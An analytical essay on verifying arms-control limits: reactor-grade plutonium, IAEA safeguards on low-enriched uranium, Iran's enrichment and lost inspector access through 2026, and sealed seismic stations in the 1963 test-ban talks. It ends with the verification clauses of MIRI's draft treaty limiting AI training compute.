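Alexander DeVolpi, a retired reactor physicist from Argonne National Laboratory, has argued against the official American position for decades. In a two-part 2015 review in the newsletter *Physics and Society*, he proposed that plutonium should count as weapon material only if a country could make it into weapons, test them and produce them for its armed forces. By this standard, he considers heavily irradiated plutonium "effectively demilitarized". Every nuclear-armed state has paid to make purer material, and in the 1980s the United States considered spending billions of dollars on a plant to turn reactor-grade plutonium into weapon-grade. He thinks nobody would consider spending so much if the cheaper material were nearly as good.

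DeVolpi also thinks that the 1962 test proves little. The American government has published the yields of most of its other tests but not this one, and he infers that the result was disappointing. He suspects that officials overstated its success. The plutonium may also have been purer than the label suggests. Before the 1970s American officials used "reactor-grade" for anything with more than 7 per cent plutonium-240, and the Department of Energy has not said whether it was using the old definition or the new one. Bruno Pellaud, a former deputy director general of the IAEA, put the plutonium-240 content at 12 per cent, relying on a private source, and the World Nuclear Association, an industry body, gives a figure that implies 13 or 14 per cent.

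Jones (2013) addressed these doubts in *What Was the Pu-240 Content of the Plutonium...?* by working out where the material could have come from. In 1957 the American plutonium works at Hanford received an order for plutonium with 20 per cent plutonium-240. The fuel kept rupturing in the reactor, and after nearly two years Hanford had only about 10 kilograms at 15 per cent. Jones reasons that the Americans would not have turned to Britain for plutonium with a lower plutonium-240 content than this. Mark recalled in 1993 that the test used the highest plutonium-240 content available, and by mid-1962 experimental fuel in British reactors could have supplied plutonium with 20 to 23 per cent. Jones concludes that the material was very probably reactor-grade even by the modern definition.

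This is a good argument against the figures of 12 to 14 per cent, but it does not establish the plutonium's composition. The tests that fit the government's description took place between January and December 1962, and in January the British fuel would have been less heavily irradiated than it was by the summer. Plutonium from today's power reactors contains the equivalent of over 30 per cent plutonium-240, so whichever estimate for 1962 is right, the American claim about that material rests on classified calculations.

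Jones and DeVolpi are partly answering different questions. DeVolpi asks whether a government with a choice would put reactor-grade plutonium in its arsenal, and no government is publicly known to have done so. Jones agrees that anyone with a choice would prefer weapon-grade, but he is concerned about a country that has reactor-grade plutonium and could get purer material only slowly and at some risk, so that the alternative is no bomb at all. He says Sweden and Pakistan once planned to use it, though neither did. DeVolpi says the Swedish programme used only weapon-grade material. For an arms agreement, Jones's question matters more, because the other parties would fear a few crude bombs as well as a reliable arsenal.

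There is less disagreement on this narrower question than the tone of the dispute suggests. DeVolpi accepts that a one-kiloton explosion would cause terrible destruction, and that a state might in theory achieve one with reactor-grade plutonium and early technology. He also accepts that the material needs the same safeguards and protection as weapon-grade plutonium. In a 1997 assessment excerpted by Edwards, the Department of Energy wrote that even an unsophisticated state could count on a yield of one or a few kilotons, and that an advanced state could make weapons roughly comparable to those made with weapon-grade material. The weaker of these claims is enough to refute the idea that the plutonium is safe without inspection.

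The IAEA applies the same safeguards to every grade of plutonium except material that is more than 80 per cent plutonium-238, an isotope that generates too much heat for a stable weapon. In 2002 Pellaud proposed relaxing the safeguards on plutonium with a high plutonium-240 content, but the agency has not done so. Since 1980 other engineers have suggested raising the share of plutonium-238 in commercial fuel, but according to Jones nobody has put these schemes into practice.

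A later proposal relied on chemistry instead of isotopes. In *Bombs, Reprocessing, and Reactor Grade Plutonium* (2006), Marsh and Stanford defended an American programme that would always keep plutonium mixed with other elements, which they said made it useless for weapons "without further processing". This is a serious reservation because ordinary chemistry can separate plutonium from other elements.

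### The International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation

In 1977 Carter also proposed an international study of alternative nuclear fuel cycles, from uranium mining to waste disposal. He hoped it would find ways of using nuclear power that carried less risk of spreading weapons. The International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation began in Washington that October with 40 countries and ended in Vienna in February 1980 with 66. Its eight working groups met 134 times, according to *The International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation* (Skjoldebrand, 1980), whose author coordinated the IAEA's technical contributions. The participants had agreed that it would be a technical study, not a negotiation, and that its results would not be binding.

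Denaturing reappeared as one of ten technical measures, which also included "spiking" plutonium with strongly radioactive material, using physical barriers and putting sensitive plants on the same site. Hanrahan (1980), in *Summary of INFCE Overview Report*, a memorandum to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, reported INFCE's conclusion that such measures could greatly reduce the risk of theft but had only a limited influence on the spread of weapons to states. INFCE judged safeguards, meaning accounting and inspection, more important than technical measures, and considered institutional arrangements, such as multinational plants and international storage of plutonium, potentially more important as well.

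Thieves who steal fuel must process it in hiding with whatever skills they have, while a government can use its own engineers and factories and may have years to prepare before it breaks an agreement. A property of the fuel that stops thieves may therefore only add some work to a national programme.

The Commission of the European Communities (1980), in its report *International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation (INFCE)*, ranked institutional measures first in importance and effectiveness, better safeguards second and technical measures last. It also concluded that the American attempt to develop radically new fuel cycles was not at all likely to produce the results its sponsors hoped for. The Commission was defending its own policy that European countries should remain free to recycle plutonium, and it said that the study had largely confirmed this policy. However, Hanrahan's account, written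 for an American regulator that did not share this aim, rates technical measures about as low.

Agreement on the limits of technical measures did not lead to agreement about plutonium. The Commission reasoned that no fuel cycle was free of risk, so countries should choose their own and rely on institutions and inspection. The American government was unconvinced. Its internal *INFCE Status Report* (1979) counted it as a loss that the study had nearly treated all fuel cycles as equal and had accepted safeguards and vague institutional measures as an adequate answer. At the final conference, the American ambassador said his country could still prudently put off any commitment to a plutonium economy.

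The study also left the dispute over reactor-grade plutonium unresolved. Its participants called commercial plutonium an unattractive route to nuclear weapons compared with a dedicated programme, but also recorded that the United States had declared it usable in weapons and that no other nuclear-armed state had challenged this. Both can be true, and a government could quote whichever suited its reprocessing policy.

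The institutional measures also had difficulties. The participants warned that multinational plants would be hard to set up and might spread sensitive technology to the partners. Governments later discussed an international plutonium store at the IAEA but never created one. In the foreword to Jones's book, Olli Heinonen, a former head of IAEA safeguards, reports that the agency was verifying only 98.6 of about 270 tons of separated civilian plutonium in 2015. Much of the rest belonged to countries with nuclear weapons, which do not have to submit it to inspection. *The history of nuclear power's imagined future*, a study of the fate of the reprocessing programmes begun in the 1970s, describes very large plutonium stocks in France, Japan, Russia and the United Kingdom that electricity companies have long not wanted to use as fuel.

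The Americans did gain support for one technical measure that depends on isotopes. The participants agreed that research reactors should run on less enriched uranium, which a state would have to enrich further to make a bomb.

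## Low-enriched uranium under IAEA inspection

Most power reactors already ran on low-enriched uranium. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment plants raise this to between 3 and 5 per cent for a typical power station. Uranium this dilute cannot explode in any bomb design, so a government that wanted a weapon would have to enrich it much further, usually to about 90 per cent. The IAEA therefore spends less effort on low-enriched uranium than on plutonium. This is the clearest case of a built-in safeguard that has reduced inspection.

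The consultants of 1946 expected to add a denaturant to bomb material. Natural uranium already contains the diluting isotope, uranium-238, and the enrichment plant leaves most of it in reactor fuel. Low enrichment is also easy to check, because inspectors may measure any material under inspection themselves and a sample's enrichment is not a military secret.

However, uranium enriched to 4 per cent is closer to weapons-grade than the percentages suggest. Natural uranium contains about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235. At 4 per cent enrichment there are 24, so the plant has already removed most of the unwanted atoms. By the standard formula for enrichment work, reaching 4 per cent takes about three-fifths of the work of reaching 90 per cent, and reaching 20 per cent takes about nine-tenths, if the plant's waste still contains 0.3 per cent uranium-235.

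### Quantities and detection times

Under the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), all but five member states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspection. Their agreements with the IAEA follow a common model, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known as INFCIRC/153. Under this model, the agency is to concentrate on material from which a state could "readily" make nuclear explosives and keep its checks on other material to a minimum.

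The agency applies this principle using two figures. A significant quantity is roughly the amount of nuclear material from which a state might be able to make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. A timeliness goal is the time within which the agency aims to detect that a state has diverted that much material. The agency bases these goals on the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into finished metal bomb parts.

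| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Customary timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days for metal, 1–3 weeks for compounds | One month |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Unused highly enriched uranium (20 per cent or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days for metal, 1–3 weeks for compounds | One month |
| Low-enriched uranium (under 20 per cent) | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

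The quantities and conversion times come from the IAEA's 2022 glossary. The goals are older. *Plutonium Isotopics*, a paper published by the Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office in the late 1990s, gives those for plutonium. To obtain 75 kg of uranium-235 in fuel enriched to 4 per cent, a state would have to divert nearly 1.9 tonnes of uranium. At 90 per cent enrichment, a significant quantity contains 25 kg of uranium-235 and would weigh only 28 kg in total.

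The one-year goal for low-enriched uranium fails the warning-time rule at the fast end of the agency's own estimates, as does the one-month goal for plutonium metal. The uranium could be in a bomb nine months before the year is up. The Australian office reports that the agency considered a two-week goal for plutonium metal but did not introduce it. Cochran also thinks the significant quantities for bomb-usable material are about eight times too large. If he is right, the figure for low-enriched uranium is probably too large as well, since it is based on the same bomb.

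### What the difference means for one factory

The agency measures inspections in person-days, each being one inspector at a plant for up to eight hours. The standard agreement limits person-days at each plant per year, and the limit depends on the plant's stock or annual throughput in "effective kilograms". For plutonium, the number of effective kilograms is the weight in kilograms. For uranium of at least 1 per cent enrichment, it is the weight multiplied by the square of the enrichment. A kilogram of uranium at 90 per cent enrichment contains 22.5 times as much uranium-235 as a kilogram at 4 per cent, but counts as about 506 times as many effective kilograms.

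Suppose a factory makes 100 tonnes of reactor fuel a year from uranium of 4 per cent enrichment. Its throughput in effective kilograms is

100,000 × 0.04² = 160

For a plant of this kind, with no plutonium and no uranium above 5 per cent, the yearly limit is 100 person-days plus 0.4 for each effective kilogram:

100 + 0.4 × 160 = 164 person-days

A factory that handles 160 kg of plutonium a year has the same number of effective kilograms, but its limit is 450 person-days. If each visit took two inspectors three days, the agency could visit the uranium factory 27 times a year and the plutonium factory 75 times. The uranium factory would handle about 53 significant quantities a year and the plutonium factory 20, so the agency could devote about seven times as much effort to the plutonium for each potential bomb.

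These are ceilings, and the agreement also requires the agency to keep routine inspections to the minimum needed for effective safeguards. Plants with no more than five effective kilograms receive at most one routine inspection a year. That threshold corresponds to 5 kg of plutonium, less than one significant quantity, or to about 3.1 tonnes of uranium enriched to 4 per cent, more than one and a half significant quantities. Operators of low-enriched plants also normally get a week's notice of a routine inspection, compared with 24 hours for plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent.

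Reactors do not get this relief, and their inspection limit is 50 person-days a year whatever fuel they use. One likely reason is that plutonium builds up in the fuel, and a state could use it in a bomb without any enrichment. Once the fuel has been used, low enrichment no longer provides protection, and the main obstacles are the fuel's radioactivity and the need for a reprocessing plant.

### What it takes to escape inspection

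An exemption in the standard agreement shows how unsuitable for weapons a material must be before inspection can stop altogether. If a state requests it, the agency must exempt plutonium that is more than 80 per cent plutonium-238. Plutonium just below that threshold counts as fully usable in a bomb. Inspection of the exempt plutonium resumes if the state stores or processes it together with inspected material.

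The Australian office asked whether plutonium with more than 30 per cent plutonium-240 might also deserve some relief, such as a goal of six months instead of three while it is in used fuel. It found this hard to justify, because the goals depend on conversion time and the extra plutonium-240 hardly changes that. Reactor-grade plutonium is worse bomb material than weapon-grade, but a state could make it into metal parts about as quickly. Low-enriched uranium earns its relief because it adds a step that takes months. (The office did want stricter checks on unusually pure plutonium, and complained that the argument over reactor-grade material had obscured the case for them.)

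The other rule allows the agency to end inspection once it determines that a state has used the material up, has diluted it beyond any relevant nuclear use, or can no longer practicably recover it (the agreement's term is "practicably irrecoverable"). Small amounts of uranium locked into an alloy or a ceramic might meet this last condition, if the agency and the state agree. If the state says only that recovering material from its waste is impractical or undesirable for the time being, inspection continues, and the two sides discuss what form it should take.

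The IAEA decides whether to end inspection of nuclear material based on what a state could recover from it, not on whether the material would work in a bomb as it is. Low-enriched uranium stays under inspection because an enrichment plant can recover the uranium-235, and the denatured uranium of the 1946 plan would have stayed under inspection for the same reason. Even after inspection ends, a state that has accepted the IAEA's newer reporting rules must tell the agency where any waste containing plutonium or highly enriched uranium is and whether the state will process that waste further.

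A state can also obtain exemptions for small amounts of ordinary material, up to one kilogram of plutonium or about 125 kg of uranium enriched to 4 per cent. That much uranium contains 5 kg of uranium-235, a fifteenth of a significant quantity. The agency continues to account for any material above the limit.

### Checks at the enrichment plant

A plant that makes low-enriched uranium can also make highly enriched uranium. Modern plants use gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas so that the heavier isotope collects at the wall. Operators link the centrifuges in groups called cascades, and they can make highly enriched uranium by feeding low-enriched uranium back through the cascades or by connecting the cascades differently. Inspectors cannot tell from measuring the declared product whether operators have also done this.

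Inspectors need to enter the cascade halls, which hold some of the industry's most sensitive designs. At centrifuge plants that declare an enrichment of 5 per cent or less, the IAEA uses limited frequency unannounced access. Inspectors can enter the halls at short notice to look around, take measurements and wipe surfaces for traces of uranium. They check whether the plant has diverted a significant quantity of uranium or enriched that much beyond the declared level. To protect the operator's secrets, the arrangement limits how often inspectors enter and what they do there. Like the missile-factory sensor of the 1987 treaty, it gives them the information they need and as little else as possible.

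Operators of factories that turn low-enriched uranium into fuel frequently declare what they have received and shipped, and inspectors arrive at random times and at short notice to compare these declarations with the contents of the plant. The aim is to cover every transfer of material within the country. Low enrichment reduces the person-days that inspectors need, but they still have to make surprise visits to factories.

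### Ruling out a secret plant

Like the denatured material of 1946, low-enriched uranium would do little to delay a government that already has separation plants. The IAEA's estimate of three to twelve months assumes that every necessary plant exists and works, and that the state has already made the rest of the bomb. A state that first had to build an enrichment plant would take much longer.

In the inspection criteria it wrote between 1988 and 1995, the agency assumed that any state might have the necessary plants, whatever was known about that state. After undeclared nuclear material and activities were discovered in some countries, the agency sought wider powers during the 1990s to look for them. The result was the Model Additional Protocol of 1997, which states may choose to add to the standard agreement. A state that accepts it must report on matters such as its uranium mines and fuel-cycle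 research. It must also admit inspectors to more places, usually at 24 hours' notice, and sometimes within two hours if they are already on the site.

If the agency then finds no sign of diversion or of undeclared material or activities, it can conclude that all the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. This conclusion, which it first reached for a country in 1999, allows it to reduce inspections at certain plants below the level set by the older criteria. A state can have fewer visits to its declared uranium if it lets inspectors look more widely for uranium it has not declared. Whether this is less intrusive overall depends on the state. A country with many fuel factories and few military secrets may benefit substantially, while one that hides unrelated military work might prefer the extra visits.

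### The enrichment cap in the 2015 Iran deal

In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers, including the United States, to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent. Iran's centrifuges could enrich far beyond that cap, so the agreement also limited how many Iran could run and restricted its stock of low-enriched uranium to 300 kg, measured as uranium gas. Hürriyet Daily News, in *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, describes the agreement as now defunct.

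The agreement with Iran also added inspection. Inspectors could enter Iran's main enrichment plant at Natanz every day, monitor the manufacture of key centrifuge parts for 20 years and follow uranium from the ore-processing plants for 25. Monitoring the parts mattered because a secret enrichment plant would need centrifuges too. American officials expected the agreement's limits to lengthen the time Iran would need to make enough bomb-grade uranium for one weapon from two or three months to about a year. The negotiators used the longer warning time to make an agreement possible, and did not offer Iran lighter inspection in return.

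The United States withdrew from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran in 2018. Iran passed the deal's 3.67 per cent enrichment limit in July 2019 and began enriching to 60 per cent in April 2021. By the formula used above, uranium at 60 per cent has undergone about 97 per cent of the work needed to reach 90 per cent. The IAEA still had inspectors at the enrichment plants and reported these steps promptly, so detection worked. The other governments had more than a year and a half to respond to the first breach, but their responses did not stop the later ones.

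### Iran at the end of 2026

Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the IAEA has had no access to those sites since. More strikes followed in the war that began in February 2026. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, reported on 19 November that in the previous quarter the agency had inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power station in Iran. In September the agency's board had referred Iran to the UN Security Council for failing to meet its obligations.

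The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent when the bombing began, or about ten significant quantities. The agency does not know where the material is or how much survives. Libnanews points out in *Iran* (2026) that failure to verify is not evidence of diversion, and Iran says that its programme is peaceful. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants then known to be operating.

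The agency has lost track of the low-enriched uranium too. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, said so in November, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*. By then the gap had lasted about 18 months, longer than even the one-year goal for this material. Inspectors have also never seen the enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. The agency planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began first. Libnanews reports that the agency still does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material. Grossi said in October that nothing indicated Iran had tried to repair or rebuild its damaged facilities. But without access, inspectors cannot rule out that Iran has both a stock of low-enriched uranium and a working plant to enrich it further.

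Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said on 29 November that the IAEA could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026). Iran's mission in Vienna had earlier argued that information from inspectors could help an attacker choose targets. *Debunking Iran's Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026), a Jewish Press editorial hostile to Iran, reports this argument and calls it an excuse. It may be one, but under Coe and Vaynman's theory, a state in Iran's position would refuse inspection for this reason even if it had no bomb programme to hide.

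## Sealed seismic stations and the 1963 test ban

Throughout the nuclear test ban talks of 1958 to 1963, Soviet leaders also suspected that foreign inspectors would be spies. In the last year of the talks, both sides considered placing sealed instruments on Soviet soil to do some of the inspectors' work. These instruments were a form of inspection that needed fewer people, rather than a built-in safeguard, because they did nothing to make a bomb harder to test. The governments had to settle how many inspectors' visits the instruments should replace, and the records of their bargaining give figures for this.

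### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

Fallout first made a test ban a political question. In 1954 debris from an American test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. Other countries could detect tests in the air from their debris, and tests at sea from the sound they sent through the water. But in September 1957 the United States exploded a device underground and contained all its radioactive products. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, explain that seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce, are the only sign of such a test at a distance.

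An explosion pushes the rock around it outwards, so the ground first moves upwards at every distant station. In an earthquake, rock masses slip past each other, and at some stations the ground first moves downwards. In 1958 this difference was the only way of telling the two apart that experts accepted. The method often failed for small events because background vibration hid the first movement. Western experts also warned that switching a few wires at a station could make an upward movement look like a downward one, so they would not rely on stations run only by Soviet staff.

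Experts from both sides met in Geneva in the summer of 1958 and recommended a network based on a British proposal for 160 to 170 control posts on land and ten ships. William Penney, who wrote the proposal, thought the network would identify 90 per cent of the earthquakes that were as strong as a five-kiloton explosion. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the rest. Soviet experts estimated that there would be 20 of these a year, and American experts estimated 100. The experts did not settle who could order a visit. The Western side wanted a visit after every suspicious event, while the Soviet side wanted a commission to decide each case, with a veto for every member.

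The scientific estimates behind these figures kept changing. In January 1959 the American delegate reported that new tests suggested the number of earthquakes resembling an explosion of a given size might be ten to fifteen times higher than the experts had assumed. The Federation of American Scientists' *F.A.S. Newsletter* (1963) reported that, four years later, witnesses told a committee of Congress that the number for the Soviet Union was two or three times lower than expected. The number of visits the Americans wanted depended on these estimates, so a Soviet official could reasonably doubt that it was a fixed scientific requirement.

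### Stations without people

In September 1962, at an unofficial Pugwash conference of scientists from East and West, three American and three Soviet scientists proposed a large system of automatic seismic stations. The stations would record in sealed "black boxes". An international authority would receive the boxes for periodic checks and analyse the records. The *F.A.S. Newsletter* (1962) reported the scientists' claim that the authority would then have to request "very few on-site inspections". By March 1963, American officials were describing the stations as large underground vaults that would stay sealed between visits by the authority's staff.

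The Soviet leader, Khrushchev, took up the idea within weeks. In his letter of 28 September, *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (Khrushchev, 1962), he called it "a sort of mechanical control without men" and offered to accept two or three stations on the territory of each nuclear power, in the areas with the most earthquakes, and others near the borders. He still held that each country's own instruments were enough to police a ban, and said he was agreeing only to remove American doubts.

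Neither government wanted to be seen as the source of the proposal. Khrushchev credited two British scientists, one of them Penney. President Kennedy wrote in December that he had heard of it as a Soviet proposal. He added that none of the American scientists who signed was a seismologist or spoke for the government. In January a Soviet negotiator called it a Western idea.

### How many visits a station was worth

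Kennedy's science adviser, Wiesner, assessed the stations in the second half of 1962 in *Memorandum From the President’s Special Assistant for Science and Technology*. He started from 75 events a year in the Soviet Union that distant stations could not identify, each at least as strong as an explosion of about two kilotons. A network of 100 automatic stations near the earthquake zones would reduce these to perhaps 20. Six to ten well-placed stations might achieve about half of that reduction. Adding stations beyond 100 would hardly lower the number further, because some earthquakes would look essentially the same as explosions even from nearby.

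Arthur Dean, the chief American delegate at the Geneva talks, explained his government's earlier demand for 12 to 20 inspections a year in a letter in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* (1963). It wanted one inspection for every five unidentified events and expected 60 to 100 such events. By that rule, Wiesner's 75 events would call for 15 inspections. Six to ten automatic stations would reduce the number of inspections to nine or ten, and 100 stations would reduce it to four. The Soviet offer of two or three inspections would have fitted only 10 to 15 unidentified events, fewer than Wiesner thought would remain with any number of stations. The Americans later relaxed the ratio, asking for seven inspections while still counting 75 unidentified events, or about one inspection for every eleven events.

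Wiesner also thought the stations themselves would need inspecting. Engineers could almost certainly build a tamper-proof instrument, but the Soviet Union could install it so that an explosion looked like an earthquake. Checking the installation and upkeep of 100 stations would involve more inspection than the visits then under discussion. These checks would be less intrusive in one respect, because inspectors would go to fixed sites chosen by the Soviet side. Investigating a suspicious tremor meant searching 200 to 500 square kilometres in a place no one could predict.

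Inspectors would not have to check every station either. If the Soviet Union had tampered with ten of the 100, visiting ten at random each year would give them about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one in the first year. Even so, Wiesner advised Kennedy not to propose the stations, but to include them in a treaty if the Soviet side asked for them and allowed the equipment to be inspected. The British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had similar reservations. He told the House of Commons in November that very many stations would be needed, that they would need servicing, and that "spoofing", or interference with the instruments, was a problem (Hansard, 1962).

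### The offers

Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy on 19 December 1962, soon after the Cuban missile crisis, and accepted inspections on Soviet territory, which his government had rejected outright a year earlier. He offered two or three a year and named sites for three automatic stations. He believed Dean had told the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, that the United States might settle for two to four inspections.

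In his reply of 28 December, Kennedy said that Dean had mentioned only eight to ten (*Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, 1963). Dean gave the same figures in his account two months later, but he also recorded that Kuznetsov had reminded him of an earlier conversation in which he had spoken of a "small" number, and that he had decided to say what "small" meant. The misunderstanding may have begun with that word, but this is only Dean's account, and he was defending himself against a public accusation.

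Kennedy also objected to the Soviet sites. All three lay outside the areas with the most earthquakes, so they would help detect tremors but do little to identify them. He wanted several stations near Kamchatka and Tashkent, and suggested that stations in Japan, Pakistan and Afghanistan could replace some of those on Soviet soil. On 7 January Khrushchev agreed to move two of his three stations, but repeated that inspection was unnecessary and that he was offering it only for the sake of agreement.

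| | Inspections a year: West | Inspections a year: Soviet Union | Stations on Soviet soil: West | Stations on Soviet soil: Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before November 1962 | 12–20 | None | "Much more" than two or three automatic | 2–3 automatic |
| November 1962 | 8–10 | 2–3 | About 10, with staff | 2–3 automatic |
| January 1963 | 8–10 | 2–3 | 10 automatic | 3 automatic |
| April 1963 | 7 | 3 | Close to the Soviet figure | 3 automatic |

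The last row comes from a joint letter in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963), in which Kennedy and Macmillan called the difference over stations "fairly narrow" without giving a figure.

### Why the trade failed

American, British and Soviet negotiators met ten times in January 1963. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 22, among U.S.S.R., U.K., and U.S. Interlocutors* shows that the two sides wanted the sealed stations for different purposes. Semyon Tsarapkin, a Soviet negotiator, said the stations were meant to check that the Soviet Union's ordinary seismic network was working correctly, and that three were enough. The British and Americans wanted them to help identify tremors, which required more stations, placed near the earthquakes. The American list had ten sites in the Soviet Union and ten in the United States.

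The Soviet reasoning addressed the old worry about switched wires, since a sealed instrument would record the same tremors as nearby Soviet stations, and comparing the records would expose a false one. But even a true record may not show whether a tremor was an earthquake or an explosion. Nikolai Fedorenko, the other Soviet negotiator, argued that distant stations must be good enough because the Americans had registered every Soviet test. The British ambassador replied that the underground explosion in question was about 50 kilotons, whereas the dispute was about explosions of less than five kilotons, or even two.

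The two sides also disagreed about what to settle first. The Soviet negotiators wanted to agree on the number of inspections and leave the details until later, because technical talks had delayed a treaty for nearly five years. The Americans would not agree to a number before they knew how an inspection would work. According to Dean, the Soviet text that Kuznetsov had read to him left it unclear whether inspectors would have a right to visit or would need an invitation. William Foster, the chief American negotiator, said a quota had no value if political conditions kept inspectors from using it. So the gap between three and seven understates the disagreement, since the two sides had not agreed what would count as one inspection.

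Kennedy was willing to accept any reasonable security measures against spying while inspectors travelled, as long as they could confirm that they had reached the right place and could move freely within a limited area. He wrote that he did not fully understand why the visits gave Khrushchev such difficulty. Khrushchev could not check Kennedy's promise that the visits would not serve other American purposes, and a state that faces the trade-off between transparency and security cannot rely on such a promise.

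Dean argued that the Soviet quota of three inspections a year would shrink further in practice, to one. The United States could never risk using its last inspection while part of the year remained, and after using one it would debate at length whether to use the next. In April, Kennedy and Macmillan raised an idea from neutral countries that would have eased this difficulty, a quota covering several years. The first Soviet reaction was not encouraging, according to *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, a newspaper report of 26 April on Papers Past.

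Kennedy also had to get any treaty through the Senate, and each American concession made this harder. Senator Thomas Dodd said that years of retreat had left the proposed inspection system a "hollow shell", and that nobody could detect underground tests below several kilotons. The Kennedy administration accepted that single tests might escape notice but thought it would probably detect a series. It was arguing that it would have enough warning, since one small secret test is much less useful to a weapons designer than a series. Dodd replied that a probability was not a guarantee. The FAS newsletter that printed his letter also estimated that automatic stations would improve identification by 15 to 60 per cent, too wide a range to settle how many inspections they could replace.

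### The treaty of August 1963

On 5 August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It provided for no inspectors or sealed stations, and it allowed underground tests to continue. Kennedy had favoured such a treaty since at least October 1962. The month before, Khrushchev had objected that a treaty like this would create an illusion that the arms race was ending, and had insisted on a halt to underground tests while negotiations continued.

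The parties had reduced the ban to roughly what each could check from outside the others' territory, though Dodd complained that tests in outer space were also undetectable. Richards and Zavales count more than 1,500 underground tests by six countries over the next three decades, about one a week. They judge that the treaty did not hold back weapons development, at least by the superpowers. It therefore did not slow the arms race, much as Khrushchev had predicted.

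Yet the treaty was signed, and its original parties have kept to its central ban. France and China, which did not join, tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980. The one serious suspicion against any party concerns a flash over the southern oceans in 1979, which may have been an Israeli or South African test. Fallout, the danger that had started the campaign for a test ban, declined substantially. By that measure, the narrow treaty did most of what people had asked for, and insisting on a full ban might have left all three governments free to go on testing in the air.

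Later improvements in instruments did not by themselves bring about a full ban. Richards and Zavales find that by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as the United States had wanted in 1963, even though governments had never built the network proposed in 1958. The FAS (1972) called for a complete ban without on-site inspection, arguing that the United States would detect cheating long before it led to a breakthrough. In 1974 the American and Soviet governments agreed only to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. By then both had built their weapons programmes around underground testing, and the end of fallout had probably weakened public pressure to stop. A complete ban that allows on-site inspection opened for signature in 1996, but it is still not in force.

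## What draft AI agreements would have to inspect

In 1963 negotiators dropped underground tests from the nuclear test ban and kept the part that each side could check from outside. No government has yet proposed an AI treaty that could be narrowed in the same way, and the most detailed guides to the inspection such a treaty would need come from researchers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025, includes a draft treaty with verification clauses. The paper defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and argues that AI companies are not on track to make it safe. It calls for states to stop anyone from building superintelligence, possibly for decades, which would require more inspection than a treaty with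 a narrower aim.

Under the MIRI draft, an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, would decide by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body beneath it would coordinate the checks.

### Limits on training

The draft measures training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. It bans any training run above 10²⁴ operations, requires permission for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leaves smaller ones unrestricted. It caps further training of models that existed before the agreement at 10²³ operations, presumably because most of the work on them is already done. The ban is strict by 2025 standards. The open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so both exceed the limit.

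To get permission to train a medium-sized model, a state must give the technical body all the training code, supervised access to the data, and an estimate of the computing involved. An American and a Chinese inspector then check that the code uses only methods on an approved list, and both must approve the run in writing at the training site. Either can refuse, so a Chinese inspector could stop an American company from training such a model.

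The technical body may also ask for copies of the model, including the finished one. Another article requires the body to pass all information relevant to compliance, unfiltered, to the American and Chinese governments. Together, these clauses could give each government the other's models, unless an annex the drafters left for later prevents it. The models would be smaller than the leading ones of 2025, which would limit the damage. Even so, a state that already fears what inspectors might learn would probably not accept these terms.

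### Finding the chips

Enforcing a limit on training requires knowing where the chips are. The draft measures computing power in units of Nvidia's H100 AI chip. Any linked group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared facility. States have 120 days to find and register these groups, and must update the register at least every 90 days. They must also give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips and wait for approval. A broken chip counts as working until the technical body certifies its destruction.

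Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. The drafters think this is feasible because few companies can make the parts. The Taiwanese firm TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing them. However, China is developing its own supply chain.

Chips already in use are harder to find. The drafters think that intelligence services can probably locate a data centre with about 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect groups of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. By their assumptions, 16 H100s would need two years to reach the banned 10²⁴ operations. At that rate, a hidden group of 1,000 would need about 12 days and could finish well before the next update of the register. A group of 100 would need less than four months.

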